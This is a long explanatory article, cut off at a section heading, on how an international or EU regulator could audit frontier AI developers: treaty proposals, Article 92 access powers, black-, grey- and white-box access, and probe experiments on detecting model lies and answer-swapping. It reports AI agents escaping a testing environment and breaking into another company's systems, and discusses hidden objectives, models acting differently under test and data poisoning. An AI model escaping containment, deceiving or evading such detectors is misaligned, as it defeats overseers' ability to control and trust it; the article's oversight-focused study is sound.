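# What an International AI Regulator's Auditors Could Inspect: Records, Models and Machines

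## What an international AI audit would be

In an international AI audit, a body that answers to several states would check whether a developer of advanced AI follows rules those states have agreed on. The auditors would see material that the developer does not publish, such as training code, records of safety tests or the electricity use of a data centre. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to demand any of this material. The European Union can demand some of it under its own law, for models that companies offer on its market. Several groups have proposed a body that could demand much more.

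The most detailed proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book was written by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research nonprofit. The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to stop anyone from building AI capable of destroying humanity. Its drafters admit that they are not policymakers, that they don't know international law well and that many of their numbers are guesses. The draft is still useful because it specifies who must hand over what, to whom, and within how many hours.

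### How a model is built and used

A large AI model is built from data such as text, code, images and, increasingly, material generated by other models. The developer filters the data and feeds it to a program with a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During the training run, the program predicts the next piece of a text, compares its prediction with what came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text, on thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so it can go back to one if something breaks.

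Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIRI's technical governance team. The paper describes a finished model as hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, from which nobody can tell with any certainty why the model made a particular choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. This makes a model harder to audit than a bank, whose ledger can be read. An auditor who has the complete file of weights still can't look up whether the model will help someone build a weapon, so she has to run it and see, or find out how the developer made it.

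The first large training run, pre-training, produces a model that is good at continuing text. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Post-training can add dangerous skills as well as improve a model's behavior, so it matters where a rule draws the line between the two stages. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty sets a lower limit for post-training than for training as a whole, and counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training. Without that clause, a developer could keep improving an old model under the higher limit for new ones.

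The next stage is deployment, in which the model answers requests on the company's servers or, if the company has published the weights, on anyone's machine. Companies also use models a good deal internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase that May. A rule that takes effect only on the release date would not cover internal use of an unreleased model.

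### Audit, evaluation, inspection, investigation

An audit checks a developer's claims and conduct against set rules, using non-public material as evidence. The company, laboratory or state body being audited is the auditee. People often use "audit" for other things, and the differences are easiest to see with a single example rule. Suppose a developer must test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and must hold back any model that fails.

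A model evaluation gives a model tasks and scores its answers to describe how it behaved on them. An audit would establish whether the developer ran the required test, whether it tested the same model that it later released, and whether anyone acted on a bad score. A site inspection is a visit to a physical place, and could reveal that a building holds 5,000 undeclared chips, but not what those chips were used for last spring. An incident investigation starts from an event, such as the arrest of someone who had instructions from a model for growing a pathogen, and looks for its causes, whether or not anybody broke a rule.

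An audit may well include an evaluation or lead to an inspection, but a regulator that only ran evaluations would have weak evidence that a system is safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives several reasons. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the scores a lot, and nobody can list in advance every ability that might do harm. The UK's AI institute has also warned that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A regulator therefore has to rely partly on how the developer behaved around the test, which leaves records that auditors can examine.

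The ISIA draft covers most of these activities in separate articles. Article XIII lets the agency evaluate models at its own facilities, and Article X provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites. Article IX mentions embedded auditors, but their job is to verify a ban on certain research inside high-risk organisations. Article IV comes closest to a general audit. Under it, a state reports a mid-sized training run before it starts, hands over the training code and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data.

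### From a rule to a cross-check

An audit checks a claim that a rule requires the developer to make. The developer needs records to support that claim, and the auditors need to check those records against a source the developer doesn't control.

Take the draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a developer who claims that its latest run used 6×10²³. The records that back this up would include the number of chips and the dates of the run. Suppose they show 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 30 days, or about 2.59 million seconds. The draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so the most this cluster could have done is

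1,000 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 2.59×10⁶ ≈ 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP.

Real runs fall well short of the maximum because chips wait for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, the cluster would have done about 10²⁴ operations, which is the limit. The developer's figure implies that it ran at 23%. That figure may be honest, if the code was poor or the machines kept failing, or the records may leave something out. The company's own files can't settle the question, since anyone who understated the total could also have altered the log. The auditor needs power meter readings, the chipmaker's delivery list, a rerun of part of the work on machines the company doesn't own, or an engineer willing to talk. Article VII of the draft includes power measurements and reruns among its methods, and Article X protects whistleblowers.

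A dishonest auditee can undermine the audit at its weakest step. It can interpret the rule so narrowly that it doesn't have to make a claim, for instance by calling a launch a "research preview". It can word the claim vaguely, or keep no records that would test it. It can also supply its own cross-check, which is the hardest trick to notice because every step then looks complete on paper.

### The proposals and where they stand

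Under the ISIA draft, all member states sit in a Conference of the Parties, which sets overall policy. A 15-member Executive Council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, approves challenge inspections by a majority of eight votes, and no member has a veto. A Technical Secretariat carries out the agency's work. According to the annotations, an AI treaty has one disadvantage compared with nuclear arms control, because it would have to create its own agency, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty could assign tasks to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had existed for more than a decade.

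Scher and colleagues would instead put the United States and China in charge, as the first members of a council that could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate the verification. They accept some loss of legitimacy in return for speed, because they argue that a rule is easier to adapt when fewer parties must agree to change it. They also concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

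Both texts first prohibit large training runs, then provide for verification. The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend is closer to an ordinary audit regime. It would allow development above a compute threshold, subject to audits of the models, the developer's information security and its governance practices. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

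In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made statements within days of each other that Gizmodo reported under the headline *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Both companies proposed less than a watchdog. Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that it would expect to pause itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It proposed research into verification and a series of conversations, but no regulator, and it didn't say what would trigger or lift a pause or who would adjudicate. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said in one paragraph that there should ultimately be an international organisation to help coordinate leading AI efforts, and that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, including a slowdown. It named no inspection or audit powers.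 The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* expressed doubt about even Anthropic's modest proposal, describing it as an extremely complex process of arms control.

Governments followed in September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published with Norway's prime minister. Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed by 21 September, but the leaders of the United States and China had not. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The call asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with "sufficient access to assess risks". It is much more tentative about an institution, proposing only that UN member states "explore creating"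 one that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The declaration that French President Emmanuel Macron organised in Paris seven weeks later, on 9 November, was weaker still. It leaves oversight to "competent national authorities", alongside independent third-party evaluation. On international oversight, the signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Published copies differ on the number of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and notes that the list is still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine states and nine companies. The Dutch copy also includes "verification" among the matters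 on which results are urgent, and the Canadian copy does not. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth.

### What would make an audit lawful

The power to audit has to come from a treaty between states or from a statute within one. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so the ISIA draft places its duties on "each Party". The state must report training runs, provide checkpoints and open buildings to inspectors. A company that refuses to cooperate breaks the law only if its own country has a statute that compels it to. The draft explicitly requires states to pass new statutes, with penalties, where it restricts research, but for training runs it relies on each state's general duty to carry out the treaty. A negotiated text would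 be better if it explicitly required statutes for training runs too, since otherwise a state could ratify it and then truthfully tell inspectors that its courts won't enforce their requests.

The law must also state what the audit is for, and the scope of each request has to follow from that purpose. Article VII of the draft does this for chips: verification is there to ensure that nobody uses them for prohibited activities. An operator could hold that sentence up against a request for its customer contracts. Article IV is looser. The agency may ask for "any additional documentation relating to the training run", which names a subject but no purpose, and would stretch to the salaries of the people who worked on it. (Even a well-drawn request can expose secrets that have nothing to do with the rule. Managed access, meaning inspection under agreed restrictions, exists to deal with that.)

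The draft provides only a limited right to contest. A state can appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a training run, and it can complain about another state's conduct or the misuse of enforcement measures. The other side must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, after which the complaint goes to the Executive Council. But the Council also approves challenge inspections, so a state that objected to one would be appealing to the body that had just approved it. A company has no standing. It can ask its government to object or go to its national courts, but the courts are useful only where they are independent.

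### A company whose home state has not joined

The agency has no legal basis for auditing a company whose headquarters, engineers and records are all in a country that stayed out of the treaty, however well it has defined the audit's purpose and scope. Under the general law of treaties, which the Vienna Convention of 1969 codifies, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. The home state therefore owes the agency nothing, and no home statute compels the company to hand over records such as its training logs.

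The company can still agree to an audit voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris declaration although the United States did not. A voluntary audit is lawful if the home country's rules on exports, privacy and trade secrets allow it, but the company can cancel it when it has something to hide.

Member states also have some leverage over the company through its activities on their territory. The ISIA draft covers every large cluster of AI chips within a member's jurisdiction, so if the company runs a data centre there, inspectors can get access to those machines under the host country's law. A member can also require an audit before the company can sell in its market, much as the European Union's own access powers apply to models on the EU market. Inspectors still cannot see records at head office unless the company decides that it values selling in that market more than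 keeping the records secret.

Beyond this, the draft offers only pressure. Members would refuse by default to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Given credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, Article XII would also let them impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military strikes, against members and non-members alike. This pressure might bring a state into the treaty, but it wouldn't give auditors the state's training logs. Its legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and extends it to pre-emptive action. International lawyers have long disputed that extension, and members can't settle the question by agreeing among themselves.

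This is the usual case at present. The United States is home to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore* reports that at the 2026 G7 summit the United States made clear that it opposes multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow if the United States and China lead, which may be right but doesn't help with a treaty that starts without those two countries.

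### One overseer or a network

Some people who want strong oversight of AI oppose a central agency. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, accepts the September call's demands for testing and independent evaluation but objects to a new institution. His model is the Internet, where one organisation develops technical standards, another coordinates critical identifiers, regional registries hand out addresses, and none of them runs the whole. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, response teams multiplied in different countries and sectors, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST connected them. Governments did not set up a world cybersecurity authority.

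Komaitis argues that a few companies hold most of the computing power and expertise in AI, so governments depend on those companies for the evidence needed to regulate them. He thinks many competent institutions might solve this problem, but one more at the top would not. Different institutions would also notice different things. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, may spot a failure in a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley misses. He would connect the national institutes through common standards, accreditation, secure channels for sensitive information and controlled access to models. A network may also be easier for states to join than an overseer, since ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) describes them investing heavily in their own computing infrastructure, models and regulatory regimes.

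The best reply accepts nearly all of this but disputes the comparison on motive. A response team that learns of a hole in its own network wants it closed, and so does everyone it warns. Sharing benefits them all, so FIRST could do its work without a right to enter anyone's building. Under a limit on training, however, each side gains by cheating while the others comply. Anthropic makes the same point about a pause, arguing that whoever continues in secret could take the lead and that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". An institute in London can share all its methods with one in Nairobi, but neither can force a laboratory in a third country to open its logs. If that country's own institute vouches for the laboratory, the network has no way to tell whether to believe it.

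Komaitis's own list points towards some kind of central body, since accreditation means little unless somebody can withdraw it. The supporters of an agency are also less centralist than his title implies. The ISIA draft relies heavily on national agencies and national intelligence services, and Scholefield and colleagues give the power to pause to a network. The two camps differ on whether anyone from outside a country has a right of entry, and on who decides when two institutes disagree. A network looks sufficient for testing products before sale, where each government wants the truth about what its own citizens will use, and it looks much easier to establish than an agency. It does not look sufficient for enforcing limits that rivals impose on one another, unless a treaty adds a right of entry and the power to settle disagreements between institutes. The Paris declaration names an existing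 network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as a way to make test results comparable across countries, but does not give it either power.

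## How deep access to a model can go

A treaty or statute that gives auditors a right of entry must also specify what they can do inside. "Access to the model" might mean using a chat window, or working alongside the research team with permission to retrain the model. Access varies in four ways: what material auditors get, how deep into the model they can see, how long they have, and what powers they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions between material, depth and time, but it treats the auditors' powers as part of depth, which hides some important differences.

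An auditor might have the power to read a company's files, copy them, run the model, modify it or interview staff. If she can read the training code, she can check it for a step that the company denied taking. If she can copy the weights, she can compare them with the file the company shows her six months later. Running the model lets her choose the inputs, and modifying it lets her remove its safeguards and test what it can do without them. Interviews may be the only way to learn which records exist. An auditor can have some of these powers without the others, just as ChatGPT customers can run the model behind it but can't read its weights.

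A short evaluation limits how much auditors can do with every other kind of access, including extra documents they have no time to read. Charnock and colleagues expect an evaluator with one to three weeks to find mostly obvious weaknesses, because she can't design new tests or repeat failed ones in that time.

An investigation in August 2026 shows how uneven access can be. AI agents run by OpenAI had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

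### What black-box, grey-box and white-box access allow

A language model turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers using the model's weights. The intermediate results are called activations. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. The program then picks one word or fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

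With black-box access, an auditor sees only what goes in and what comes out. This can still be far more than a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues count as black-box the use of saved checkpoints, of a "helpful-only" version that never had safety training, and of the model's written reasoning, as well as a switch that turns the safety filters off. The weakness of black-box access is that the auditor has to wait for a behaviour to turn up. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

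1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ,

and she needs about 30,000 attempts to bring that chance to 95%, for a single question.

Grey-box access shows some of the model's internals, such as word probabilities or some of the activations. An auditor with the word probabilities can multiply them to calculate the chance of a given answer, so a single pass through the model can replace the 30,000 attempts. This only works for an answer whose wording she already has in mind. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed.

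White-box access lets an auditor see all of a model's activations, logits and gradients, and change its internal states. A gradient shows which way to adjust each number to make a chosen output more likely. With gradients, an auditor can search systematically for an input that defeats the safeguards, while a black-box tester has to guess. The auditor can also suppress an internal signal and see how the answers change, or fine-tune the model towards a goal they choose.

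The company can allow all of this without handing over the file of weights, by keeping the weights on its servers and letting the auditor work through an interface. Charnock and colleagues warn, though, that activations and gradients might let the auditor reconstruct parts of the model. She also has to trust that the interface returns the real activations of the real model. If the company is dishonest, white-box access on its machine therefore gives weaker evidence than the same access on a machine the auditor controls.

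### What the European Commission can demand

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate models on the EU market, including with white-box access. The Commission's AI Office carries out these evaluations.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, a body of the member states, before it evaluates a model, and it needs one of two grounds. The first is to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. On this ground, the AI Office therefore has to request written information before it requests access to the model. The second is to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This ground doesn't require an earlier request for information,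 but it covers fewer models.

The AI Office may then choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. If the Commission later requests access, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, set a deadline, and mention the fines for refusal. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

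Article 92 refers only to programming interfaces and other suitable tools, including source code, as means of access. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), dated 20 July, requires the Commission's decision to specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, including for speed, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

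Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. Within that limit, the Commission can ask for programming interfaces, internal access, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask to inspect and modify the state of the system during an interaction. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the wording of Article 2 does not limit it to that. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

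The Commission can also require the provider to disable any logging of the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise, the provider could read the Commission's questions and prepare the model for the next round. However, Charnock and colleagues recommend logging who connected and what they did as a safeguard against leaks by evaluators, so if the provider keeps no such log, the Commission needs to keep one itself. The Commission also has to check whether the provider's logging has stopped. This is hard from outside, which is one good reason to ask for access to the hosting infrastructure.

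Outside experts can do the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. The Commission must consider whether the experts share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. The company under evaluation can object to the choice of an expert, giving reasons, but cannot veto it. The regulation also binds the experts to confidentiality.

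This power gives a regulator about as much depth of access as it could want, but it has gaps in other respects. Article 2 sets a deadline for granting access but not how long the access lasts, so the Commission has to settle the length in each decision. The list doesn't include training data or interviews with staff. The structured dialogue might produce some of the same answers as interviews, but Article 92 contains no power to summon an engineer. It is also unclear whether "access to model weights" would let the Commission take a copy. A company would surely argue that it does not, and that inspection on the company's own servers is enough for most purposes.

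### Whether the Commission has used the power

The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It has used them to request information but, as far as public reports show, had not issued a decision requesting access to a model by 6 December. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described them as the first use of the new powers.

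The Act's powers are meant to escalate in this order, starting with requests for information, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Before using formal powers, the AI Office prefers to hold a technical dialogue with the provider, and it may use those powers if dialogue isn't sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

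The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents have put this approach under strain. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment at all. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions and an open letter from three policy groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and Pour Demain. The groups urge the EU to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers, starting with evaluations, and complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

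Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and that formal probes could open within the month. The Commission can ask for a model before then, because Article 5 of the July regulation lets it use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings.

In September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA's access is not evidence that anyone has used the power in Article 92, because that power belongs to the Commission.

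The AI Office is meanwhile asking experts how it might go further. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, of 27 November, invites proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, which gives outside evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Its questions include whether the evaluators should see training data and internal deployment logs, whether they should stay continuously or for a fixed term, and how they could widen the scope after starting. Article 2 leaves most of these questions open.

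### Two scales for comparing audits

Regulators and companies need shorthand for how deep access goes, and two papers from January 2026 propose one. Charnock and colleagues start from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

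| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning and a switch for the safety filters | Topics in the training data, the standing instructions (system prompt), assertions about internal test results, design and performance of the safety filters | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, word probabilities, responses of the safety filters | Detailed description of the internal test methods, settings for tools and data access | At least 20 business days |
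| AL3 | White-box: all activations, logits and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator chooses, direct access to the safety filters | Breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, rules on employee access | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues think AL1 suits a minor update or a low-risk model, and that companies could provide AL2 today. AL3 would suit a model with a big jump in ability, particularly if its release depends on the evaluation. When they wrote, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Even AL1 would have given evaluators more than they were getting. Apollo Research and the UK's AI institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

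*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4) to grade how much an outsider can rely on an auditor's findings. Charnock and colleagues instead grade what goes into the audit.

AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a particular system, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues consider it the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and assesses the company as a whole. Auditors assume less at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they monitor continuously and can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally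 feasible yet.

An auditor can easily rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an auditor who gets every gradient through the company's own interface has AL3 access, but may still depend on the company's word for which model is behind it. A national regulator may be content with AAL-2, because it can use courts and fines to punish a company that lies. Rival states that hold one another to a limit on training would want something close to AAL-4.

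### Does deeper access always give a better audit?

The case for deeper access is strongest when auditors are looking for something the model's behavior doesn't show. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that external evaluators need access to activations by default wherever a model might behave differently under test. It also argues that they should get whatever access the company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that the external evaluators don't need it. Apollo sells such evaluations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but a company that used activations to support its own safety claim would find it hard to explain why an external evaluator should do without them.

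The best-known experiment on the question is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden flaw and ask others to find it without telling them what it is. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the weights and the training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only an interface to the model did not. This is evidence that a black-box audit can miss something important. It is weaker evidence for white-box access in particular, because the training data might have revealed the objective without any look at the weights. Goyal and colleagues also cite a comparison of deception detectors by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, which found only a weak advantage for white-box methods.

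Goyal and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do the audit. They varied how deep the probe's access to the audited model went, how many queries it could make, and how many adjustable numbers it had, a stand-in for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices. Their charts plot the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which somewhat inflates the scores.

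**Fairness.** In one task the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. The models were 1,650 small classifiers, each of which took in five numbers and gave a yes or no. The quantity to estimate was the fairness gap, the difference between the two groups in the model's average prediction:

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |.

The probe got between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger probes, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is defined by the model's outputs and the difficulty is mostly sample size. With n queries, simply comparing the share of yes answers in two equal groups could give a typical error as large as 1/√n, which is 0.5 for 4 queries and 0.1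 for 100.

**Manipulation.** Another task tested whether the probe could detect a dishonest developer. The auditor sends a query to one of 1,500 small classifiers, and the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible while reversing the answer. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

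The probe stayed at about 0.5 when it had only the yes-or-no answer, regardless of the number of queries or amount of computing power. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, which is far from proof of cheating. Extra queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe had access to more than the answer.

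The cheating developer in this experiment also made the auditor's job easier by passing on the real activations for the substituted input. Goyal and colleagues think forging many layers of activations would be harder than flipping an answer, which seems right, but they didn't test it.

**Lies.** The last task used full-sized language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are billions of weights). Given a question and the model's reply, the probe had to classify the reply as honest or a lie. It was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts, some honest and some dishonest. In the dishonest ones, the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The instructions were hidden from the probe.

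Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts. More transcripts helped a great deal when the probe had no access to hidden layers, and nearly made up for the lack of access. The score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

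The averages hide large differences between models. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when it used only the text of the replies. Mistral was also the only model where adding deeper layers kept improving the score and where more transcripts could fully make up for missing layers. A regulator that based its access requirement on experiments with Gemma might therefore require too little access to Mistral.

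The probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, such as a model denying knowledge it has because the user has stated a harmful purpose. With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model under similar pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. On these lies, probes with access to hidden layers scored slightly worse than those using word probabilities alone. Extra training transcripts also tended to reduce the scores on new kinds of lies. This is probably because the probes learned the peculiarities of the lies in their training set, and the hidden layers gave them more of these to learn.

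So deeper access doesn't always give a better audit, but this is not a strong reason to withhold it, because access lets an auditor use the hidden layers in her detector or leave them out if they mislead it. The main danger is overconfidence. A score of 0.99 on her own test set doesn't show whether the detector will catch kinds of lies she hasn't thought of, and putting "white-box audit" on the report's cover would make readers less likely to suspect that it had missed some.

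Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access don't appear to be substitutable, while Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can replace one another. They disagree less than it seems, because whether substitution works depends on the task. An auditor measuring fairness can do nearly as well with more queries as with a view of the internals, but no number of queries can overcome the limits of black-box access if she suspects that the developer is swapping the answers. For detecting lies of a familiar kind, more transcripts can make up for less access, but it takes about thirty times as many to reach a slightly lower score.

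These experiments also leave out most of what a regulator might ask for. They go no deeper than access to activations, so they don't test the value of copying weights, fine-tuning a model or reading its training data, which may have decided the 2025 game. The fairness and manipulation tasks used toy models, and the lies came from a benchmark. The scores are a lower limit on what an auditor could achieve, since a better probe might score higher with the same access.

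Even so, the results suggest a change to Charnock and colleagues' scale. Their AL2 includes word probabilities but not activations, although their own definition of grey-box access covers both. It therefore leaves out the addition that helped most in detecting lies. A company could add the activations from one hidden layer to AL2 without handing over gradients or weights, and this would probably help more in checking for deception than the rest of AL3.

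The EU regulation requires that access be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, which leaves room for bargains of this kind. But fixing such a bargain before the audit begins would be risky. A company that planned to swap answers would readily agree to give the auditor outputs and a generous allowance of queries, because the probe could not detect swapped answers at all with that form of access.

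## Training data and its lineage

Every team that found the hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game had access to the model's training data as well as its weights. Training data is useful to auditors because people can read it, unlike weights, and because some rules concern the data itself. For example, a ban on training with stolen medical records applies even if the model never repeats one.

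A training dataset, its documentation and its lineage are separate things. The dataset is the collection of files the model learned from. The documentation describes that collection, usually as a list of sources and sizes. The lineage is the record of where each item came from and what the developer did to it before training.

Any one of a dataset's contents, lineage and documentation can be in order while another is not. A dataset may consist entirely of harmless text that the developer had no right to use, and without lineage nobody can tell. The documentation may correctly name a web forum as a source even though someone has planted 250 malicious posts there. A developer may have perfect internal lineage records but leave an embarrassing source out of its published documentation.

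### One document from source to model

Suppose a chemistry teacher answers an exam question on a web forum and signs the post with her name. A stranger adds a comment that ends in an odd string of words.

**Collection.** The developer's crawler, a program that downloads web pages, copies the page. The record should contain the page's address, the date, the forum's instructions to crawlers on that day, and a hash of the raw page (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes). Forums edit their pages and their instructions, so an auditor who visits a year later can't reconstruct what the crawler found.

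**Licence.** EU copyright law lets companies mine works that they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The record should show whether the developer relied on this exception or on a licence, and how it checked for opt-outs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work by the Data Provenance Initiative that found licence information missing or ambiguous across widely used datasets. A developer can use a model to fill in missing entries, but the model may invent them, so the record should label them as guesses.

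**Filtering.** Programs strip out menus and adverts, then reject documents that look like spam, contain personal data or describe something hazardous. The teacher's post might fail because of her name or because of the chemicals she mentions. The record should give the filter's version, the post's score and the cut-off. The developer should also keep a sample of the rejected documents, because the accepted ones can't show whether the filter removed hazardous text or there was none to remove.

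**Deduplication.** Other sites have copied the post, and the developer keeps only one copy so that the model doesn't train on the same text dozens of times. If the forum has opted out but the kept copy comes from a site that hasn't, the lineage won't show the opt-out. The record therefore has to list every duplicate.

**Mixing.** The developer decides how much of each source to use. It may train the model on every chemistry post four times and leave out half of the news articles. The stored dataset then differs considerably from the data used in training, and auditors can trace one to the other only with a record of the proportions, the repeats and the documents in each training step.

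### Text written by other models

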